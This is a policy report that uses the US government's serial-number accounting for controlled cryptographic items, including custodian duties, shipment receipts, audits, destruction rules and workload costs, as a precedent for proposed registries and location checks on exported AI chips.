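# Accounting for controlled cryptographic items as a precedent for AI chip registries

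## Encryption equipment, AI chips and the idea of a registry

A controlled cryptographic item (CCI) is a piece of American encryption equipment that is unclassified when it holds no key but that the US government still tracks, usually by serial number, from manufacture to destruction. Typical examples are secure telephones, military radios and network encryptors. An AI chip registry is a proposed central record of which organisation holds each high-end AI chip, and where. The United States restricts who may receive such chips abroad but has difficulty seeing where they go after sale, so several researchers and members of Congress want a way to track them. The government has tracked encryption devices, which are also portable, unclassified and valuable, for decades, and this work has left extensive records.

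### Devices and keys

An encryption device converts speech or data into a form that an eavesdropper cannot understand, and a compatible device at the other end converts it back. This definition roughly follows the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems (2015), the interagency body that sets rules for the government's most sensitive information systems. Such equipment belongs to the wider field of communications security, or COMSEC, which protects messages by encrypting them and by controlling the equipment and keys used to do so.

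A key is a number, usually a random or random-looking string of bits, that sets up the device and that operators change from time to time. In the traditional arrangement, two devices of the same model loaded with the same key can read each other's messages, while a third with a different key cannot. Keying material means keys in any form, including printed lists, punched tape, microcircuits and electronic files. A device that holds a key is "keyed", and one without a key is "unkeyed" and can neither send nor read protected traffic.

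Keys and the devices that use them carry different risks, so the government controls them separately. Someone with a stolen key and a compatible device can read the traffic. Stealing an unkeyed device doesn't give access to any traffic, but the thief can take it apart to study the design, or alter it and put it back. The glossary describes a "compromised key list", and devices will not make a secure connection to equipment whose key appears on it. Operators can also replace a leaked key, but neither measure recovers a missing device.

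The STU-III, a secure desk telephone, shows how this worked in an ordinary office. It made normal calls over the public network, and a small removable device, the crypto-ignition key, unlocked its secure mode. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Operational Instruction for the Secure Telephone Unit (STU-III) Type 1* (1998), a phone with the ignition key removed was an unclassified CCI, and its holder only had to guard it against any reasonable chance of theft, sabotage or tampering. With the ignition key inserted, the phone took on the classification of the key inside it, and a cleared person had to keep it in view whenever people without the right clearance were nearby. Staff removed the ignition key when they left for the day, and nobody could ship keys in the same container as a phone.

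Each STU-III was also accountable by serial number to a central Air Force office. Where foreign nationals had access to the phone, a responsible US citizen had to verify every month that it was still there. But the same instruction barred units from adding stricter controls that would discourage general use of the phone, presumably because it could protect conversations only if people used it.

### What makes an item a CCI

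The Committee on National Security Systems defines a controlled cryptographic item (CCI) as a secure telecommunications or information system, or an associated cryptographic component, that is unclassified and handled through the COMSEC material control system or an equivalent. That control system is a separate logistics and accounting channel, with numbered accounts and codes for how closely to track each item. Its purpose, according to the definition, is to provide "accountability and visibility". The committee's glossary describes accountability as the principle that an individual is entrusted with equipment and is answerable for its loss or misuse.

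The CCI label can apply to a complete device or to a part that works only when installed in a larger machine. In the car-phone version of the STU-III, for instance, the controlled part sat in the trunk. AI chips pose a similar problem because a chip leaves the factory as a component and reaches its user inside a server. A registry's designers have to choose whether to count chips or servers.

The National Security Agency (NSA) approves the devices that become CCIs. According to *Operations Billet Specialty*, a Navy training text, it also develops national policy on the control of COMSEC material and produces most of that material. Private firms design and manufacture some of the equipment under a program in which the NSA supplies algorithms, standards and evaluations. The agency also has a say in foreign sales. No agency has so broad a role in the chip trade, where private companies design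 and sell the product and the government is involved mainly when a chip is due to cross a border.

CCIs are mostly government property, but contractors and allies own some. The Defense Investigative Service's COMSEC rules for contractors set requirements for companies that acquire and own them. According to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Command, Control, Communications, Computer, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (C4ISR) and Communications Security* (2020), NATO members, Australia and New Zealand take title to the COMSEC products they buy through the US government, while the United States keeps title to what it transfers to other countries. The accounting therefore doesn't require the United States to own every device, but it does seem to depend on who holds them. The holders are armed forces, agencies, defense contractors and allied governments, nearly all bound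 by orders, contracts or treaties. An airman who mishandled a STU-III could be punished under military law, which would not apply to a computer reseller in a third country.

### AI accelerators after sale

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip built for training and running AI models. Many are GPUs, processors first developed for rendering graphics. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use the term "AI chips" only for these high-end chips, not for the processors in phones and home computers. Training a leading model often takes thousands of AI chips working together. The paper argues for governing AI through its hardware because chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share.

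Ordinary accelerators have no equivalent of encryption equipment's unkeyed state, so anyone who has one, along with a server and electricity, can use it. The worst losses of encryption equipment involve keys, which the government can cancel, whereas the value of a stolen accelerator lies in the hardware itself.

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, some of which cover what happens to the chips long after they are sold. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the January 2026 policy for China and Macau requires an exporter to confirm that no barred user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. Licences also require buyers to identify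 downstream users and restrict resale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) questions how much this achieves in practice, since traders can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

The way the industry sells its products makes this harder. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors supplying many small resellers scattered around the world. Chip designers and server builders are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they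 knew that the reseller meant to divert the goods, though they have a duty to ask if there are warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable under US law, but checking their records without their governments' help may be impractical.

BIS has the quantities and end users named in licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records add up what exporters have shipped over time but do not show what is in a building today. The general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only Data Center Validated End Users, which are data-center operators that BIS has approved in advance, must keep such logs and report twice a year. For everyone else, BIS relies on trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits abroad. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification”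 Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. This gap matters if smuggling is anywhere near the scale of one estimate that Tavenner cites, of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

### Recording custody and checking location

A chip registry would fill the gap with ownership and location records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which owners and data-center operators tell a central regulator what chips they have and where the chips are, and every sale requires an update giving the new owner and location. Sastry and colleagues, drawing on 2023 proposals by Shavit and by Fist and Grunewald, put the duty to report on producers, sellers and resellers, and would have manufacturers give each chip a unique physical identifier. Auditors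 could then check the registry for signs of diversion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the last recorded holder would be responsible for a chip that goes astray, much as a named person is responsible for a CCI.

Location verification is any method of finding out where a chip is after sale. Someone can visit the data center, inspect it by video or ask the owner to send in a particular chip. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns a reply signed with its unique cryptographic key, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Chip Security Act, which was under consideration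 for the Senate's annual defense bill in November 2026, would require some form of location check.

A registry records who should hold a chip, while a location check establishes where the chip is, though people often conflate the two as "chip tracking". Suppose an operator in Malaysia registers 1,000 accelerators at its own address, then secretly ships half of them to China. The registry entry would not change, so only a location check would expose the move. If the operator instead sold all 1,000 to the company next door, which a barred Chinese firm secretly owns, every chip would still be in Malaysia and would pass a location check set to confirm the country. A record of the new holder, followed by an investigation into who owns it, could expose the problem.

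Each method also has gaps that the other partly fills. A ping can find only a chip that is installed, powered and connected, so it misses chips in a crate or warehouse, which a registry can list. But a registry contains only what people report to it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that an evader could add older, unregistered hardware to newer, tracked chips to train a larger model than the regulator knows about. A serial number on a sticker is also easier to forge than a cryptographic signature from a running chip.

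Proposals for tracking AI chips tend to pair a registry with checks on the chips themselves. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats a central registry as a complement to ping-based checks. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. Communications security (COMSEC) accounting has long combined the two, and the official glossary uses "inventory" for both the list of items charged to an account and the act of verifying that each of them is present.

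### What the comparison can test

Writers on chip registries have tended to use nuclear material as their model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares nuclear material accountancy with a registry that follows chips from fabrication to destruction, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy with uranium. Encryption equipment is a closer match in at least one respect, because it consists of manufactured objects with serial numbers. Inspectors cannot count much of the nuclear material they check, so they have to weigh and sample it. The CCI system may therefore show whether a government can track valuable hardware by serial number for its whole life, how much labour this takes and how many items are lost.

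Written rules are the easiest evidence to find but the weakest guide to how well the controls work, because they establish what custodians must do and not whether they do it. Workload records show how many hours and staff the controls required, at least for the organisations that kept them. Audits come nearest to a direct test because someone compared the records with the items actually held, though only for the accounts examined and on the day of the audit. Cases of capture and espionage show how the controls failed when someone was trying to beat them, but they can't yield a failure rate because they include only the cases that came to light. There is much less experience to draw on for AI chips. The evidence consists of policy designs, some early use of location checks and tracking software, and cost simulations that are only as good as their assumptions. Any further extrapolation from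 encryption devices held by governments and their contractors to millions of accelerators in commercial hands has to rely on arithmetic.

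## The rules for tracking an item from factory to destruction

Each military service writes its own manual for COMSEC accounting, under instructions from the Committee on National Security Systems and the Defense Department. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures for Navy Tiers* (2017) is among the most detailed public manuals, and also covers the Marine Corps, the Coast Guard and the Military Sealift Command. In the Navy's system, a central office keeps the master records, while the units that use the equipment keep custody of it. Control depends on an unbroken chain of receipts, accounting records such as inventories and destruction reports, and immediate reporting when something goes wrong. The Defense Department was replacing the accounting software when the Navy issued the manual, so some of the computer procedures have probably changed since.

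### Accounts, custodians and central offices

An organisation can obtain COMSEC material only through a COMSEC account, which has a six-digit number and a list of the items charged to it. If a unit can't draw equipment from an existing account in its own organisation or nearby, it asks its superior command to confirm that it needs a new account. A command led by an admiral can confirm its own need. The superior command also checks that the storage area is secure and decides what the unit should hold. The unit's commanding officer then appoints a custodian and at least one alternate. The unit then applies to the Naval Communications Security Material System, the office that runs the program, and lists every device by model and quantity.

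The Navy allows at least 45 days for all this. It distributes nothing to an organisation without a valid account number, so the account works as both a permit to hold equipment and a record of it.

The custodian must be a US citizen and a permanent member of the armed forces or civil service. The lowest eligible grades are E-6, a mid-level enlisted rank, and GS-7 in the civil service. Alternates can be one grade lower but share responsibility for the account equally. Anyone who has lost a COMSEC post for poor performance is ineligible. The commanding officer must personally sign each appointment letter, and a new commander must sign new letters within 60 days of taking over. If a civilian does the job, the position description must make it full-time.

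Custodians take a 15-day course. In the Navy and Coast Guard they should complete it before appointment, but if no place is available they can start work after completing a set of qualification exercises and attend within 90 days. Alternates have 180 days, as do Marine Corps custodians. Commanding officers also have mandatory training, which takes about two hours.

A central office of record keeps the master list for its own service or agency. The Army's office maintains a continuous and exact record of the material that accounts must answer for centrally, according to the U.S. Army's *Comsec Accountability*, an older training text. The NSA's National Office of Record gives these offices guidance and checks that they follow common standards, according to the Department of Defense's *Communications Security (COMSEC)* (2008). The arrangement looks more like a group of registries under one supervisor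 than a single national list.

Besides keeping records, the Navy's COMSEC office opens and closes accounts, manages training, sets audit standards, evaluates losses and makes the final decision on waivers. This gives it a detailed view of the system, but it also has to judge how well its own procedures work.

### Accounting legend codes

The accounting legend code (ALC) sets the minimum accounting controls for an item, according to NIST's *accounting legend code*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agency that produces the item assigns the code. The Navy's 2017 list has five:

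| Code | Material | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| ALC 1 | Physical items | Centrally by serial number, from production to destruction |
| ALC 2 | Physical items | Centrally by quantity, from production to destruction |
| ALC 4 | Physical items | Locally by quantity, once the central office has a record of first receipt |
| ALC 6 | Electronic keys | Centrally, from production to destruction |
| ALC 7 | Electronic keys | Locally, by the facility that generated the key |

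Controlled cryptographic items in the COMSEC system carry accounting legend code (ALC) 1 or 2, so a central office tracks all of them, by serial number under ALC 1 and by quantity under ALC 2. An inventory of ALC 2 items would reveal a missing device, but not one that someone had replaced with an altered unit of the same model. Under ALC 1, the replacement would also need the right serial number to go unnoticed.

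An item's ALC determines how people account for it and does not depend on its classification, which determines how they must store and handle it. Some Top Secret material carries ALC 1, and so does some unclassified material. The government can therefore track an individual encryptor for its whole life without requiring everyone who handles it to have a security clearance.

An older U.S. Army training course lists only codes 1 to 4. Codes 1 and 2 mean the same as in the Navy's list, but the course includes a code 3, which the Navy's list lacks, and has no codes for electronic keys. Under the Army's rules at the time, its COMSEC logistics office could raise an item's code, but only the NSA could lower one. The Navy likewise forbids accounts to lower a code when they correct an error in the records. Without these limits, a busy unit could avoid some of the accounting by relabelling its equipment.

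### From the factory to the user

Suppose a factory has finished a network encryptor, coded ALC 1, for a Navy shore station. Most COMSEC items receive an accounting number at the point of origin, and later reports identify the device by this number and its model designation. Serial numbers also have to follow a standard format so that several computer systems can match them. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Procedures for Serially Managed Materiel Requiring Owner Visibility* (2024) requires new purchase contracts to limit vendors' serial numbers to 30 characters, using only letters, digits, dashes and forward slashes. If an older item arrives with a number that breaks this convention, the receiving depot has to suspend it until someone decides what to do with it.

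The Navy's issuing office in Norfolk, Virginia, stores equipment that is ready for use and ships it to accounts. The encryptor travels without a key unless the key cannot be removed. The sender may use a government courier, a military air service, registered mail or a commercial carrier, among other methods, but may not leave the package in a postal drop box. A commercial carrier must be a US firm and must give several written assurances, including that it can report a lost package's last known location within 24 hours and that it will keep packages in a security cage during long stops.

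The packaging must reveal tampering, and the label gives the recipient's office or job title, not a name. The Navy strongly discourages sending CCIs abroad on foreign-owned aircraft. A 2013 revision of the U.S. Army's *Safeguarding and Controlling Communications Security Material* (2012) requires shipment by the U.S. Diplomatic Courier Service to some foreign destinations.

Accounts use a standard form, the SF 153, to transfer responsibility for an encryptor. The sender lists the encryptor on a transfer report, encloses a paper copy with the shipment and sends electronic copies to the recipient and the central office. Within 24 hours of shipping, the sender must also tell the recipient how the package is travelling and what is in it. When it arrives, the recipient inspects the wrapping for tampering, checks the contents against the form and has three business days to send a receipt to the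 sender and the central office. The receipt transfers accountability from the sender to the recipient's account. In Europe, the U.S. Army has used a paper version in which the recipient files a copy of the form, returns the original to the sender and sends another copy to the Army's central office.

If the contents don't match the form, the recipient corrects the list, with two people initialling every change, and files a receipt that excludes the missing items. If a package arrives without a form, the recipient asks the sender to confirm the contents. If the sender is unknown or hasn't replied after seven days, the recipient informs the central office and files a possession report, which adds the item to the records without a documented transfer.

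The sender has a reason to chase a late receipt, because the encryptor stays on its books until one arrives. If a CCI shipment is still missing five working days after the expected delivery date, the recipient must contact the sender, which then tries to trace it. If nobody can find it, the Navy assumes that it is lost. For COMSEC shipments in general, reminders called tracers go out 30, 40 and 50 days after shipment. A sender that has heard nothing within 60 days of the first tracer, or about 90 days after shipment, must report an incident. A company that sells AI chips has no similar reason to chase a receipt once it has been paid, although a registry could create one by keeping the seller accountable for the chips until the buyer confirmed receipt.

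At the shore station, the custodian issues the encryptor to the radio room, where someone signs a hand receipt. One signature is enough for an unkeyed CCI, but physical Top Secret material needs two. The user doesn't need a security clearance while the device holds no key, but the Navy normally restricts access to US citizens whose duties require it. If the person who signed transfers, retires or is away for more than 30 days, the custodian has to take the device back and reissue it, though the commander can extend the limit to 60 days. Failure to use and keep hand receipts is a reportable incident.

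The custodian's file of hand receipts is the only record of who holds equipment within the unit. The central office's records show which account has the encryptor but not that it is in the radio room. The office therefore doesn't have to process every move within the unit, but an investigator trying to find out who last had the device must get the file from the unit. The designers of a chip registry would similarly have to choose whether to record the company, building or rack that holds each chip.

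Custodians can also supply units outside their own organisation, such as an aircraft squadron visiting a base. The two sides first sign an agreement on who is responsible for what. A unit may draw material from only one account, with two exceptions, both for units away from their home account. The rule presumably reduces the risk that two custodians each think the other is keeping track.

### Inventory, handover and audit

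The Navy's central office starts an inventory by sending the account a request. The custodian checks the listed items against what is physically there and reports the result, and the system reports any differences between the central and local databases. Reconciliation means explaining each difference, which may have an ordinary cause, such as a receipt that never reached the central office.

If the encryptor is missing and no document shows a transfer or destruction, the custodian has to report an incident. With the COMSEC office's approval, the account then files a relief-from-accountability report, which takes the item off its books. If the encryptor later turns up, a possession report puts it back. The central and local records can therefore agree even after a loss, so anyone judging an account would need to see its write-offs as well as its latest inventory.

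The published intervals vary with the task and the service. The Navy's also apply to Marine Corps and Coast Guard accounts.

| Check | Service and date of the rule | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Formal audit of an account | U.S. Navy, 2017 | Every 24 months |
| Custodian's self-assessment | U.S. Navy, 2017 | Twice a year |
| Optional signed count of everything issued to a work center | U.S. Navy, 2017 | Twice a year |
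| Check that keyed CCIs are present where foreign employees have access | U.S. Navy, 2017 | At least monthly |
| Check that a STU-III is present where foreign nationals have access | U.S. Air Force, 1998 | Monthly |
| Inventory and reconciliation with the central office | U.S. Army, older training course | "Periodic" |

In the optional count, two people in the work center check every item issued to them and sign a single list. They can then discard the individual hand receipts. Work centers that run in shifts also take inventory when the watch changes.

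Each of these checks can be done without looking at the device itself. The Navy forbids staff to open sealed crates of equipment just to confirm that the contents are complete, although someone must open and check them before installation. Until then, an inventory of crated stock depends on labels and seals.

A change of custodian is a good time for an inventory, since the new custodian becomes answerable for everything on the list. An alternate can run the account for up to 60 days while the custodian is away, after which the commander must appoint a new custodian. The commander may authorise an inventory before, during or after a temporary absence. The Navy also recommends a visit from one of its training teams when the custodian or commander changes, and it pays for one visit in each audit cycle. But custodians can serve for any length of time, so an account may go many years without a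 new custodian checking it.

Eleven regional teams support the Navy's audit program. To qualify, auditors must take the custodians' course and a seminar, observe one audit, and conduct two under supervision. They must repeat the seminar every 36 months. Custodians use the auditors' inspection manual for their self-assessments, so they know in advance what an audit will cover.

The audit teams also train custodians and answer their questions, and the Navy encourages custodians to see them as a "right-hand asset". The findings of a training visit normally go only to the unit and the Navy's COMSEC office, which should make custodians more willing to admit problems. But auditors may later have to assess practices that they or their colleagues recommended. Superior commands can also audit the accounts below them in place of the teams, and they too have some interest in a good result.

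Audits have to be frequent enough that the records they check still exist. If a type of record must be kept for two years, the Navy lets units destroy files from 2014 at any time from January 1, 2017. An audit every 24 months should usually take place before such files are destroyed, but a much later one might find records missing.

### Destruction

Units may not destroy COMSEC equipment on their own initiative. When the shore station no longer needs the encryptor, the custodian waits for the Navy's COMSEC office to decide what to do with it. If the office authorises local destruction without setting a date, the unit has 90 days to carry it out. Missing that deadline without a waiver is an incident. The unit must also wait until everyone on the same network has working replacement equipment, since destroying a device too early could cut off communications.

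Two authorised people with suitable clearances destroy the encryptor and complete the report immediately afterwards. The Navy excuses the second person only in an extreme emergency, such as an enemy attack or a natural disaster. The encryptor stays on the account's inventory until the account reports its destruction to the central office. Accounts report destroyed ALC 1, 2 and 6 material at least monthly.

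The second person matters more at destruction than at most other stages because nothing will be left to count. If a transfer report is false, the supposed recipient may say that nothing arrived, but a false destruction report could let someone keep or sell a device while the records looked complete. A chip registry would have the same weakness if owners could report accelerators as scrapped without a witness or physical evidence.

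### The supply system and the Army's serialization program

The Navy keeps CCIs in the COMSEC system throughout their life cycle, but the Army and Air Force account for them through ordinary supply channels. In 2008 the Department of Defense allowed its components to use the COMSEC system, an equivalent control system or a combination of the two, as long as CCIs remained accountable and visible. Classified devices and unencrypted keys had to remain in the COMSEC system.

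The Department of Defense's *Communications Security* (2021), which replaced the 2008 policy, no longer describes this choice and instead refers components to the national committee's instructions on CCIs and COMSEC material. The supply route appears to remain available, because the Defense Logistics Agency's 2024 procedures still include a program for tracking CCIs.

An Army supply regulation reproduced by Barton Community College assigns classified COMSEC equipment to COMSEC custodians. Unclassified equipment goes to property book officers, who keep the records of a unit's general property, and to retail stock accounts. A one-character inventory code identifies the controlled items within this much larger system. The Defense Logistics Agency (2024) lists the code for a CCI as 9.

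The Army tracks individual devices through its Controlled Cryptographic Item Serialization Program. According to DPAS's *Unique Item Tracking (UIT) Reporting*, a help page for the Defense Department's property accounting software, everyone who holds reportable items must send their transactions to a central registry. A property book officer therefore keeps the unit's own record and also reports to the registry, where the serial number can be traced from one unit to the next. The program is part of a wider Defense Department effort to track certain kinds of equipment item by item, including small arms, some missiles and rockets, radioactive sources and parts related to nuclear weapons.

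The Defense Logistics Agency says the Defense Department set up its tracking program for controlled cryptographic items to meet the NSA's requirements for tracking complete devices. The program's procedures aim to track each item by serial number from when it enters the department's logistics system until the department disposes of it or ships it outside its control. Tracking resumes if the item comes back.

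The owner and the warehouse each keep a record, and they exchange a message containing the item's serial number whenever something changes. They can also compare daily transaction counts and reconcile their location records. Warehouses don't have to shelve items by serial number, so identical devices with the same owner and in the same condition can be stored together. The department no longer allows its components to create new programs of this kind, but a general code now covers other serial-numbered items that need tracking.

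Transfers between services are awkward because there are two systems. The Navy's software accepts only COMSEC account numbers, so it cannot record an Army supply address as the recipient of a CCI. A Navy custodian must obtain authorisation, telephone the Army's accountable officer and ship the device with an ordinary supply form. The custodian then removes the device from the Navy's records with a relief-from-accountability report, which is also used for missing items, and cites the authorisation in the remarks. When the Navy receives a device from the Army, the Navy custodian files a possession report.

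In each case the device disappears from one set of books and appears in another, and the link between the entries depends on people filling out the paperwork correctly. The same problem could arise if several countries ran separate chip registries and a data center moved its hardware from one country to another.

### Contractors

Defense contractors can have their own COMSEC accounts, and they must follow the rules even for CCIs they own. Navy account numbers that begin with 87 normally belong to contractors. These accounts often lack the automated system, and transfers to and from them generally use paper forms. A Navy custodian who receives a device from such an account reports it electronically to the central office and returns a signed copy to the contractor. The Navy's COMSEC office reviews and authorises any release of Navy material to contractors and helps the NSA set up their accounts.

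Contractors also face outside checks. Under the Department of Defense's 2021 policy, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency monitors their COMSEC practices. It also examines their COMSEC accounts during its wider security reviews of company facilities, in coordination with the NSA's central office of record. The NSA separately audits the accounts under its own central office. Oversight of contractors is the part of the CCI system most relevant to the AI chip market, where private companies own nearly all the hardware. However, defense contractors accept these inspections as a condition of government work.

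In a Navy account, contractor employees can serve as clerks under close supervision, witness routine tasks, and issue CCIs to users, but they cannot be custodians or alternates. Only government employees may issue the keys that protect government traffic.

### Waivers and lapses

The Navy expects that units will sometimes be unable to follow the rules. Commands can request waivers of the requirements for custodians, for example, but a waiver lasts at most a year and does not renew automatically. Serious violations can lead to prosecution under the espionage laws. The Navy treats many smaller lapses, such as some cases of late destruction, as "practices dangerous to security". Units record some of these in their own files without reporting them, so the central office doesn't learn of every lapse.

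The Navy acknowledges that units have missed shipments, received them very late, or lost control of material because they failed to keep their account details up to date.

Another difficulty is that most of the controls produce a signature, and people can sign without looking. An inventory is reliable only if the person doing it checks the items against the list. Requiring a second signature makes a false destruction report harder to make, but two colleagues who trust each other may both sign for something that only one of them saw. An account's files could therefore be complete and consistent while a device was missing.

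## The workload of the accounting and the lighter categories created to reduce it

Receipts, inventories and second signatures all take staff time, but the Defense Department does not appear to have published a total cost for COMSEC accounting. A total would be hard to assemble because the department has seven central offices of record, according to the DoD Inspector General, and much of the work falls on custodians in individual units. The available figures are partial and come mostly from the Navy. The government also created categories of equipment with lighter accounting rules in 1985 and 2012, and its reasons give some indication of how heavy the burden had become.

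### The cost of counting

For *The Implementation of Unique Item Identification for the Navy's Communications Security Equipment*, Calimlim, Cooney and Phan (2010) interviewed supervisors at the Navy's repair shops for encryption equipment in San Diego and Norfolk. Two people at each shop counted its stock twice a year.

| Facility | Items | Staff-hours per count | Staff-hours per year | Cost per year | Cost per item per year |
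|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 9,837 | 160 | 320 | $36,800 | $3.74 |
| Norfolk | 7,860 | 320 | 640 | $26,880 | $3.42 |

Each count took about one minute of staff time per item in San Diego and about two and a half in Norfolk. Norfolk's staff had to travel to 17 units around the Hampton Roads area and find someone available at each one, so the spread of the equipment mattered more than the quantity. The study's dollar figures are less reliable than its hours. It puts an hour of labour at $115 in San Diego and $42 in Norfolk, but describes the San Diego rate as 37% higher when it is nearly three times as high.

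Both estimates assume that the count matches the central record. Calimlim and colleagues describe resolving discrepancies as manual and labour-intensive. Their model of an inventory allows each of two people 16 hours to count the devices and 16 more to trace discrepancies, plus eight hours for someone at the central office. On those assumptions, resolving discrepancies takes more labour than the count.

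The Navy also counted equipment more often than national rules required. Those rules called for an inventory of keys twice a year and of equipment once a year, but the Navy required its accounts to count everything twice a year.

The Navy had about 440,000 COMSEC items in 2010. At the two shops' rates, counting them all twice a year would take 14,000 to 36,000 staff-hours and cost about $1.5 million to $1.6 million. These estimates are probably too low, since a repair shop holds thousands of devices, while a ship or battalion has to go through the same procedure for far fewer. They also leave out training, receipts, shipping, destruction and audits. San Diego's 320 hours are about a sixth of a full-time job, but an account needs a custodian all year, so keeping custodians is likely to cost much more than the counts.

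Better labels could speed up the counting but are expensive to introduce. The Defense Department wanted a machine-readable mark on its more valuable equipment, and a Navy engineering center asked five suppliers to quote for 81 labels. The quotes ranged from $22 to about $82 per label. Even at $22, labelling all 440,000 items would have cost $9.7 million. That figure excludes the cost of finding the devices, attaching the labels and connecting the new system to the existing software. Calimlim and colleagues expected handheld scanners to halve the time a count takes, but conceded that the return on investment would not be high.

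The NSA raised a separate concern about the central registry that was supposed to hold the label data. Even if individual records were harmless, a database of all the COMSEC equipment might need a higher classification. A chip registry could have a similar problem, because a list of every large group of accelerators and its address would be valuable to spies and thieves.

### Custodians, safes and paper keys

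Four officers at a Marine Corps communications school described the staffing burden after the 1991 Gulf War in *The Communications Security Material System* (Dillon, Fox and colleagues, 1992). Each Navy or Marine Corps account needed at least four custodians, and the Marine Corps had accounts down to the level of the battalion or squadron. Custodians had to attend a one-week course within 90 days of appointment. In some units the post was an extra duty, and the officers complained that commanders gave it to people they considered expendable.

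The Marine Corps barred communications officers from serving as custodians, to separate the people who used the material from the people who accounted for it. This made it harder for one person to take something and cover it up. But the custodians, who typically came from personnel or operations staff, often did not know the equipment or circuits they were supplying, and many communications officers stopped paying attention to the accounts.

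Most of the workload that the paper describes came from keys. The keys were then on paper, and every account had to hold enough for its users plus a 90-day reserve. After a spy case in the 1980s, the Navy required two people to be present whenever anyone handled classified keys, from collection to destruction, and required double locks on the storage. A ship could manage this fairly easily, but ground units struggled to find the extra qualified people and safes, and the Navy eventually gave tactical units waivers.

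In the Gulf, custodians drove many miles across open desert to collect shipments, and they could not keep up once the ground offensive began. Some units also lost copies of a key set shared by all the services, so everyone in the theater who used it had to change to a new edition. The Army coped better because it set up an office in the region to store and distribute keys. Dillon and colleagues may have chosen the worst examples, since they were arguing for the Marine Corps to do the same and relied on interviews and after-action reports without measuring hours.

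Much of this work would not arise in a chip registry, because keys expire and need constant replacement, while an encryptor or an accelerator can stay in the same rack for years. The Navy's inventory figures are therefore a better guide to the workload of tracking chips than the complaints from the Gulf.

### Electronic key management

The NSA planned to switch from paper to electronic keys by the end of the 1990s. Dillon and colleagues expected a personal computer, a secure telephone and electronic storage devices to replace safes, paper and logbooks. A unit could then receive new keys over a radio or telephone circuit within hours, without sending anyone to fetch them.

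The Electronic Key Management System caused much of this change. The Naval Communications Security Material System's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2010) says the system automates the generation, distribution, accounting and destruction of electronic keys, and lists "minimizing costs" among the policy's aims. The system also manages the records of physical devices.

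Even with automation, people had to find the devices and look at them. In the inventory process that Calimlim and colleagues set out, nearly every exchange between the account and the central office was electronic, and the two manual steps were physically counting the items and resolving discrepancies. Automation helped more with keys, which can be sent over a network, than with equipment.

Computerised accounting had a mixed effect on staffing. The minimum number of custodians fell from four per account in 1992 to a custodian and one alternate in the Navy's 2017 manual, but the training course grew from one week to 15 days. Custodians also had to keep up with nine amendments to the Navy's rules between July 2010 and February 2015. A security checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Training* (2026) still lists poor training of account managers as a medium-severity failing, because it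 can lead to mismanaged records and lost keys. The Naval Communications Security Material System maintains records for accounts on both the electronic system and its successor, the Key Management Infrastructure. Nobody can say how much labour the computers saved without staff hours from before and after the change.

### Secure telephones and the 1985 category

The other way to reduce the workload was to change the rules. NTISSI 4001, the instruction that created the CCI category, dates from March 1985, according to a reference list in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC activities comply with DoD Directive C-5200.5*. Under the older approach, the type of equipment determined how people had to handle it, regardless of its location or use. High-grade encryption devices normally needed special handling.

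NSA documents from 1984 and 1985 suggest why the government wanted a new category. As NSA (1985) reported in its in-house journal, the Defense Department's secure telephone network served only about 2,500 locations. Newer secure telephones cost between $12,000 and $25,000 each, and the agency expected to have about 14,000 of them within five years. But a directive from President Reagan required the agency to provide secure communications for as many as 500,000 users, starting in 1987. The agency responded with the STU-III, a secure telephone with a target price of less than $2,000.

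This would have multiplied the number of secure telephones by about 35. The NSA called the physical handling of so many devices "a major concern" and reported that it was rethinking its rules to reduce the constraints on users and make the equipment more attractive to them. The controls would depend on how and where people used a device. A telephone inside the NSA's compound would need less control than one overseas that foreigners could easily reach. The Air Force's 1998 rule on monthly checks followed the same principle.

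Contractors were another reason for change. The government usually lent them secure equipment, and NSA's *Protection of Government Contractor Telecommunications* (1984) called this "a severe burden" because there was not enough equipment for all of them. Contractors who couldn't get any had to send classified information by courier or registered mail, or deliver it in person. The 1984 instruction let contractors charge the cost of secure communications to their government contracts.

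In October 1984, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced in a memorandum that contractors could buy equipment directly from approved vendors. In the part reproduced in NSA's *Telecommunications Protection Bulletin* (1985), he predicted that the vendors' stocks would end the need for emergency loans from the military. NSA promised in the same bulletin that the new telephone would be unclassified when unkeyed. Selling classified devices to hundreds of companies would have been awkward, so a category of unclassified but controlled equipment suited the plan. However, officials complained here about a shortage of devices and did not mention the labour of accounting for them.

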